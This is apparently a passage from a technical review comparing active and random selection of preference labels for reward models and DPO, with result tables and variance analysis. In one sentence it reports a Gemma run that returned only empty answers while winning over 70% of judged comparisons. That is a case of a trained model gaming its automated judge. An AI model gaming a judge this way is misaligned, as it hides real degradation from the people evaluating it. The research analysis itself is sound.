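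*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) compared a rule like that of Muldrew et al. with random selection in online DPO. The experiments used four models of up to 7 billion parameters, about 10,000 labels per run and three random seeds. The table shows how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model on harmlessness prompts. The judge in each row both supplied the training labels and decided which answers won.

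| Judge | Llama-3.2-3B, random / active | Qwen3-1.7B, random / active | Gemma-2B, random / active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-7B | 86.3% / 87.5% | 60.2% / 60.5% | 54.9% / 75.9% |
| DeBERTa | 73.7% / 96.5% | 97.9% / 96.7% | 78.9% / 97.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | 77.1% / 72.7% | 60.9% / 61.5% | 73.6% / 72.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 85.5% / 78.5% | 85.1% / 66.4% | 68.5% / 65.1% |

Active and random selection each had the higher average in six of the twelve settings. The three largest gains for active selection came in settings where results from random selection varied widely between seeds. The clearest difference favoured random selection by 19 points, for Qwen3-1.7B with GPT-5-mini, where the standard deviation across seeds was about one point. With three seeds and a more typical standard deviation of three points, a gap must reach about seven points to be statistically significant, so the experiment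 could have missed moderate gains.

Win rates can also rise while a model gets worse. In one Gemma run with Beaver-7B as judge, the model ended up returning only empty answers while its win rate exceeded 70%. With this judge, Gemma's accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points under random selection and barely changed under active selection. The losses varied greatly between seeds, and Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may help mainly by preventing such collapses.

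Each round of labelling and training took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds without it, a 20-fold difference. The extra time is a strong objection to active selection when another model supplies labels quickly, but less so when an expert needs several minutes for each label.

The rule tested here favours comparisons with large predicted reward gaps, where labels tend to carry little information, so the null result is not evidence against leverage-based selection. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active rule.

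### Evidence that active selection can help

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) found a large gain with a different rule. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, which wrote 16 answers to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 small networks, all using the same language-model features, predicted each preference. The algorithm requested a label for the pair whose predicted probability varied most across the ensemble. To first order, this variance is σ′² times the variance of the logit, so the rule favours pairs whose logit is uncertain and whose predicted probability is near one half.

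With fewer than 20,000 labels, the active method matched the win rate that an offline baseline reached with 200,000. This tenfold reduction cannot be attributed to active selection alone, because the active method also updated both the language model and the reward model after every 64 labels, while the baseline collected all its labels on answers from the starting model. The active method also adjusted the training signal slightly, which prevented performance from collapsing.

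A fairer comparison is with Asghari and colleagues' online method that picks two of the 16 answers at random. They report a further gain from active selection over this method, but they show the size of the gain only on a plot. The two methods' reward models also have different final layers, although using the larger layers did not improve the other algorithms.

The projected thousandfold saving at one million labels comes from fitting the curve 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b) to each method's win rate. For the saving to grow from tenfold at 20,000 labels to a thousandfold at a million, the exponent b must be about 2.2 times as large for the active method as for the offline one. The projection also assumes that the offline curve still holds at a billion labels, 5,000 times as many as were tested.

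One example shows how random selection wastes labels. When the model was asked to classify a sentence's sentiment, random selection chose the responses "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A label on this pair gives almost no information about which classification is better. The active rule instead chose two responses that disagreed, "positive" and "Neutral."

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) compared eight selection rules on two datasets, using three language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. D-optimal design on the last layer's features performed best, whether or not it took earlier labels into account. Unlike Dope, their version weights each comparison by the estimated σ′.

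Finding the best batch exactly is too slow, so they approximate it by ranking comparisons by σ′ times leverage, with leverage computed as if the whole pool had been labelled. In the earlier pool of 10,000 comparisons, where 100 lie along a rare feature, if all choices are equally close, the first 100 labels all go to the rare feature. They also suggest sampling comparisons in proportion to these scores, which would split the labels evenly between the two features, as a D-optimal design does.

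### PreferenceEKF and the value of a better fit

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) tested active selection with very few labels, though on simulated control tasks and not language models. Its method, PreferenceEKF, first trains a small reward network on eight labelled comparisons. The path the weights take during this training defines a 200-dimensional subspace, and the method represents its uncertainty as a normal distribution over that subspace. After each new label, an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, updates the distribution without retraining on old labels.

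PreferenceEKF chooses the next comparison by sampling 100 networks from the distribution and picking the comparison whose label should be most informative about which network is right. Zhou and Biyik applied this selection rule to five ways of estimating uncertainty, each with 60 further labels, across 12 tasks and 12 seeds. The table gives the advantage of active over random selection in average log-likelihood during training.

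| Method of estimating uncertainty | Active minus random | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation (a normal distribution around the fitted weights) | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random sampling of last-layer weights | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network) | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Active selection helped the ensemble most, but active PreferenceEKF still scored 0.05 higher than the active ensemble. Active selection raised PreferenceEKF's score by 0.01, so PreferenceEKF with randomly chosen comparisons still scored about 0.04 higher than the active ensemble. In this experiment, a better method of fitting the reward therefore helped more than choosing the comparisons actively. PreferenceEKF and the last-layer method gained nothing from two simpler selection rules, one based on disagreement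 between sampled networks and the other on the uncertainty of the predicted label.

Zhou and Biyik used networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, and they say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models as large as language models. Restricting the weights to a subspace found with eight labels may also exclude rewards that later labels would support, although random subspaces performed about as well once they had enough dimensions.

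### When random selection should do well

Random selection gives close to the lowest possible average error if the pool covers its features evenly. Suppose each comparison lies along one of d separate features, with a fraction pₖ of the pool along feature k. If curvature is equal, random selection gives an average logit variance of d/n, up to a constant, whatever the fractions are. The lowest possible average is (Σ√pₖ)²/n. The table applies these formulas to 100 features.

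| How the pool divides among the features | Average variance, random | Average variance, best design | Worst comparison, random | Worst comparison, D-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 100/n | 100/n | 100/n | 100/n |
| In proportion to 1/k | 100/n | 67/n | 519/n | 100/n |
| In proportion to 1/k² | 100/n | 16/n | 16,350/n | 100/n |

In the second row, the best design needs a third fewer labels to reach a given average error, but a D-optimal design needs four fifths fewer to reach a given error on the worst comparison. Active selection can therefore greatly reduce error on rare cases yet show little benefit in a test that averages over ordinary prompts.

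Random selection is riskier when the label budget is small. If 1% of comparisons reveal an important feature, a random sample of 60 has a 55% chance of including none of them, while a sample of 1,000 almost always includes at least one. Once every feature has some labels, however, a larger budget doesn't remove the differences in variance shown in the table.

Adaptive selection has less to gain when comparisons are near-ties. In the experiment of Aouad and colleagues, 33.6% of labels changed, which is the share expected if every comparison had a logit of about 0.7. At that logit, σ′ is 0.22, close to its maximum of 0.25, so earlier labels would be of little help in identifying more informative comparisons. *ActiveDPO* likewise predicts that active methods will perform similarly on very noisy datasets. The choice of features still matters, because a rare feature needs labels even when comparisons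 are near-ties.

The experiments only partly match these predictions. The ensemble's large gain with 60 labels fits the prediction for small budgets, but the results for PreferenceEKF and dropout show that the gain also depends on the learner. Oh and colleagues attribute their null result to the current model already producing varied, informative answers. Yet Asghari and colleagues also chose among the current model's answers and found a gain. The selection rule could plausibly explain the difference, although the models, training algorithms and labellers also differed.

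Another result is harder to explain through information about logits. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, collected answers from 30 language models and compared nine ways of choosing pairs. Their two new rules, which favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, beat both random selection and a rule that seeks the greatest uncertainty, for reward models and for language models trained with DPO. On some datasets, they matched or beat methods that don't use reward estimates with one-sixth of the labels.

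Large gaps may work better here than in Oh and colleagues' experiment because answers from 30 models differ more in quality than answers from one. A pair with a clear contrast can also give the model a good answer to imitate during DPO, even if the pair's label was predictable. Neither explanation follows from the bounds on logit error.

### Labels from models and labels from people

Most of these comparisons used labels from other models. Asghari et al. drew each label from the Bradley-Terry model, using rewards from a model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Zhou and Biyik did the same with the control tasks' built-in rewards. Oh et al. and Melikidze et al. used AI judges or reward models.

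When a single reward function generates the labels, preferences contain no cycles and labellers have no conflicting tastes. Drawing the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model also makes the noise independent, as the theorems assume. The theory's assumptions can still fail if the trained model cannot represent the labeller's rewards. Partly for this reason, Asghari and colleagues chose a labeller much larger than the trained model, hoping its more complex choices would make the results carry over to people.

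Zhou and Biyik also tried labels from crowdworkers, and none of the five methods predicted those labels well. They attribute this to differences among the crowdworkers, which a single normal distribution over reward functions can't represent. Their synthetic labels were also fairly clean, with roughly 5–15% favouring the worse option.

Independent tests are also scarce. Of the direct comparisons described here, only Oh and colleagues' comes from researchers who weren't proposing or recommending a selection method. The experiments with APO, ADPO and ActiveDPO also came from the methods' developers. Zhao and Jun used recorded human choices, but they were testing their own rule.
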